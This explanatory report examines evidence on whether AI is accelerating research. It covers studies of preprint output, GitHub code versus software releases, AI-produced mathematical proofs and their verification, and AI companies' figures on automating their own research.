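If slow steps limit what AI can do for research, AI should have a large effect on the tasks it performs and a smaller one on finished results. Researchers have studied this effect in scientific papers, software and mathematical proofs. AI companies have also published figures about their own research, but outsiders can't easily check those figures.

### More papers

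AI has very probably increased the number of papers. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. They come from arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core fields of AI so that the boom in AI research would not inflate the results.

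Few scientists say whether a language model helped them write, so the study inferred it from their choice of words:

1. Abstracts from before 2023 served as samples of human writing.
2. GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, rewrote these abstracts, and the researchers compared how often each word appeared in the two versions.
3. An author counted as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract looked enough like the rewritten ones.
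4. The researchers compared how many papers adopters posted before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using a model.

AI adoption was associated with 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors who probably found English hardest, judging by their names and institutions. Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia posted 43.0% to 89.3% more papers, depending on the repository, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the gain came from faster writing, because a tool that sped up experiments should have helped native speakers about as much as everyone else.

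The study can't prove that the language models caused the increase. It can detect an adopter only when that person posts a paper, so the recorded date of adoption may fall at the start of a productive period that would have happened anyway. Scientists who try new tools early may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. On the other hand, today's effect could well be larger, because the detector misses people who heavily edit a model's text and the data end before models that can reason at length arrived.

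More papers add more knowledge only if the average paper's new content doesn't fall too far. If arXiv authors post 36% more papers but each contains 27% less new knowledge, they contribute no more than before. As a rough measure of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They also scored the writing's complexity by the length of its sentences and words.

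More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Editors can therefore no longer treat sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research. The reversal doesn't show whether AI-assisted papers are worse on average, however. Many good preprints from early 2024 would also still have been under review in June, and so not yet published.

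### Wider reading, narrower topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report much larger differences in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a study of 41.3 million natural science papers from several eras of AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

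These ratios compare different people, so they don't measure how much AI changed any one scientist's output. A scientist in a rich laboratory with a lot of data is more likely to use AI, and would probably publish more than others even without it. Kusumegi and colleagues removed these lasting differences by comparing the same scientists before and after they adopted AI, and found a far smaller gain. The two studies also cover different tools, because Hao and colleagues include the older kinds of machine learning that scientists use to analyse data.

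Although individual scientists who used AI did better, Hao and colleagues found that AI-assisted research as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. It moved towards the areas with the most data and led to less follow-on engagement between scientists. They conclude that AI seems to automate established fields more than it opens new ones.

Kusumegi and colleagues, by contrast, found signs that scientists read more widely after adopting language models. They were 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were on average about four and a half months younger and slightly less famous. But the breadth of what scientists read is only weak evidence about the breadth of what they investigate, since a biologist can read more widely and still choose to study the protein with the most data.

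### Whether more papers could slow science

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could harm science even if it makes every scientist more productive. They compare the present use of AI to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth. Like Chu and Evans, they suggest that scientists have limited attention, so a large volume of papers can keep new ideas from getting noticed.

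Their essay also describes how AI can introduce errors that take years to find. Machine learning had already led to mistakes in more than 600 papers across 30 fields before generative AI spread. Of over 400 papers that used AI to diagnose Covid-19, none produced a clinically useful tool. Good predictions can also keep a bad theory alive. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' movements accurately by adding more and more small circles to the orbits, but improving their predictions this way would never have led them to put the sun at the centre.

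Narayanan and Kapoor start from the claim that progress has been constant or slowing "by any available measure", which is stronger than the evidence allows. Researchers still dispute whether disruption has declined, and Fort and colleagues found in census data that breakthrough patents per dollar of research rose. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the slowdown is much clearer per paper and per researcher than in total. The citation data of Kusumegi and colleagues also count against the attention argument, since authors who used language models cited work that was slightly less famous.

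A commenter on the essay objected that it describes the language models of July 2025, while the heads of AI companies are predicting what very different future systems will do. That is a good reason not to treat the essay as refuting Amodei's forecast. The essay's warning about current tools still stands, and the mistakes Narayanan and Kapoor list have already happened. They also think AI could help by checking code and finding errors in papers, if journals and funders rewarded scientists for that work.

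### From code to finished software

Software development is easier to track than scientific research because developers leave a record of nearly every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools between 2022 and 2026.

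The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete tasks without supervision. The table shows the combined effect of all three. A commit is a set of related changes saved together, a pull request is a request for others to review changes before they are added to the main project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

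| Output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 180% increase in commits therefore led to a 30% increase in releases. To get these numbers, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They didn't compare developers in the same week because many who appear not to use AI use it privately. Adopters and their matches had followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it less likely that adopters were already speeding up.

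This evidence does not come from an experiment. Demirer and colleagues mention a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower. Other studies found gains of 35 to 40%. Better tools may explain part of the difference.

The gains also shrank after release. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, with a sharp increase in Apple's App Store and little change on SourceForge, a site for downloading free software. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues tracked. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The data don't show whether many of the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover the good ones, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

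Demirer and colleagues think that people have become the bottleneck, because they still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate from the way the gains shrink that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that it is very hard to substitute one for the other. If writing code accounts for half the value of producing a release, and developers do no more of the other half than before, then under the weak-link formula with this elasticity, unlimited code would raise output by only 26%.

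That is close to the observed 30%, but it isn't independent support for the weak-link theory, because the elasticity comes from the same data. The pattern could also have other causes. An AI agent may write 500 lines where a person would write 100, in which case part of the growth in code isn't useful output. Developers may also use AI mainly for small additions that don't justify a new release.

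### Open problems in mathematics

Papers and apps are easy to produce in bulk, so they are weak evidence of discovery. Mathematics provides better evidence because the open problems AI has solved were posed before the AI existed. Proving a theorem also doesn't require growing cells, recruiting patients or building a factory, so AI could speed up a whole mathematics project far more than a laboratory one.

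Many of the AI results concern the Erdős problems, hundreds of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They range from neglected puzzles to questions central to whole fields. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved one of the important ones, the unit-distance conjecture. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten further results, which the company selected itself. According to Quanta Magazine, they came from the model Astra and included solutions to three more Erdős problems.

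Some mathematicians found one of these results less original than it first seemed. Scientific American reports that the key step in Astra's work on the soficity problem, a question in algebra, combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the later paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Combining existing ideas is a normal way to make progress, but the earlier papers suggest that people were not stuck on the problem. AI may therefore have brought the solution forward by less time than the problem's age would imply.

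### How often AI succeeds

Announcements of solved problems give little information about how often AI fails. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that also records failures. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of the Erdős problems, picked the 68 unsolved ones he considered most significant and difficult. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this quality.

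Five leading models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but with the failed attempts included, the total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

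The test may also understate what AI can do, because writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean.

By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month. This is a remarkable change in under three months, since Bloom chose the list for its difficulty. These results don't establish a rate of progress, though, because OpenAI used a different, unreleased model and did not have to keep to Epoch's budget.

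### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by that model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro. These figures are OpenAI's own, and a success rate can't be calculated from them because one group may answer several problems and OpenAI may have held back correct but minor results.

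The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted said the release contained solutions to hundreds of open questions but did not endorse the findings.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up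 2.4% of the release. The share with errors is probably higher, because experts had examined only part of the release by then.

Nearly two months later, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries about serious errors in the rest. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Some of the questions it answered are so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model invented them, which would mean that nobody had been trying to solve them.

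### Checking and understanding the proofs

A Lean proof guarantees that a formal statement follows from accepted axioms. Someone still has to check that this is the statement the paper claims to prove. For OpenAI's most famous result, the formal statement did not match the paper's claim. Epoch AI fixed the formal statements before its models started work, which removes most of the risk of such a mismatch.

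In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. The company said its model took 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise it in Lean code and verify it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean code does not match the proof in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, so the answer may well be correct. But a month after the announcement, mathematicians still had no explanation in ordinary language that they knew matched the verified solution.

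OpenAI's claim about another Millennium problem is more doubtful. In late October, the company announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month, then released it after criticism. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit rejects claims that the proof solves half of the prize problem and says the committee's reports mostly check whether the Lean code matches the written claims.

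An even bigger claim followed in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of AI, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. The summary adds that researchers verified the proof soon afterwards, but it does not say who they were or how they checked it. A result this important needs better confirmation before it can serve as evidence of what AI has achieved.

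These cases suggest that human checking is becoming the bottleneck in mathematics. If a specialist needed one week per manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 14 years. AI could shorten the checking by translating more proofs into Lean, but this would not make the proofs easier to understand. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, had simplified his own work. He was not sure that anyone understood the proof, and nobody had finished checking it.

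An engineer can use a fast algorithm without understanding it, but mathematicians need to understand a proof because they use its ideas to find the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the Fields medalist William Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the field. Many good questions remained, but he had answered the famous ones and his proofs were hard to follow. AI could have the same effect if it answers a field's main questions in a form that few people can understand.

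AI may also change what mathematicians tell each other. Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas secret. That would slow the people who still choose the problems and develop the theories, but the slowdown would not show up in a count of solved problems.

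### AI companies' own research

AI research matters most for forecasts of acceleration because it can produce better AI, which can in turn speed up the research. It is also the field where the figures depend most on AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work. It also reported that month that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress, which is the threshold in its safety policy.

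These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude does 26% of the work instantly and people do the other 74% at their old speed. Research then goes 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI worked instantly, it would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace. The actual gain was probably smaller than 35%, because people had to supervise Claude and its share may include experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. But extra experiments can lead to discoveries, so the formula is only a rough guide.

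Cunningham and colleagues (2026) judge that the feedback from AI to AI research is currently too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger. This fits the threshold calculation in the section on automated research, in which AI had to do roughly half to five-sixths of the work before the feedback could sustain itself. If Anthropic's figures are right, Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months. At that rate it would pass half within another six months, but the last tasks may be much harder to hand over than the first.

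### Whether the gains fade or arrive late

AI has changed early outputs much more than late ones, for two possible reasons. The gains may shrink at each later stage because each stage needs human work that AI hasn't made faster. In that case, a tenfold improvement in writing code will do almost nothing for finished software until AI also takes over reviewing and testing. The gains may also be delayed because reviews, releases and discoveries take time, in which case output will keep rising for years even if AI stops improving.

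Impressive early outputs can't settle whether AI is speeding up research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, quotes Demis Hassabis's description of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". If the world has about ten million researchers, that would be a century of work by all of them. Biology did not advance by a century, because knowing a protein's shape is one step among many. Blekhman compares the present to the productivity paradox, the long period when companies bought computers without any visible effect on productivity, which did not surge until the mid-1990s.

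Fields where ideas quickly become results offer the best test, because delay can explain less there. Developers can release software within weeks, so the small increase in releases suggests that gains fade rather than arrive late. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and interactive agents raised them by another 20%. But interactive agents also increased the amount of code by 741%, so very little of the extra code led to extra releases. Demirer and colleagues could follow the same developers for several more years. If their releases kept rising without new tools, delay would be the better explanation.

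Quanta Magazine reports that within days of the unit-distance result, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. This is only one case, and it involved a proof that people could read. A better measure of AI's effect on later work would be what share of the 722 manuscripts mathematicians build on over the next few years, compared with human papers on problems of similar importance.

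Medicine can't yet provide a comparable test. If AI helped scientists find a promising drug in 2025, and development and trials take ten years, patients won't get it before 2035. The number of new drugs approved in 2026 would therefore be the same even if AI had doubled the productivity of drug discovery.
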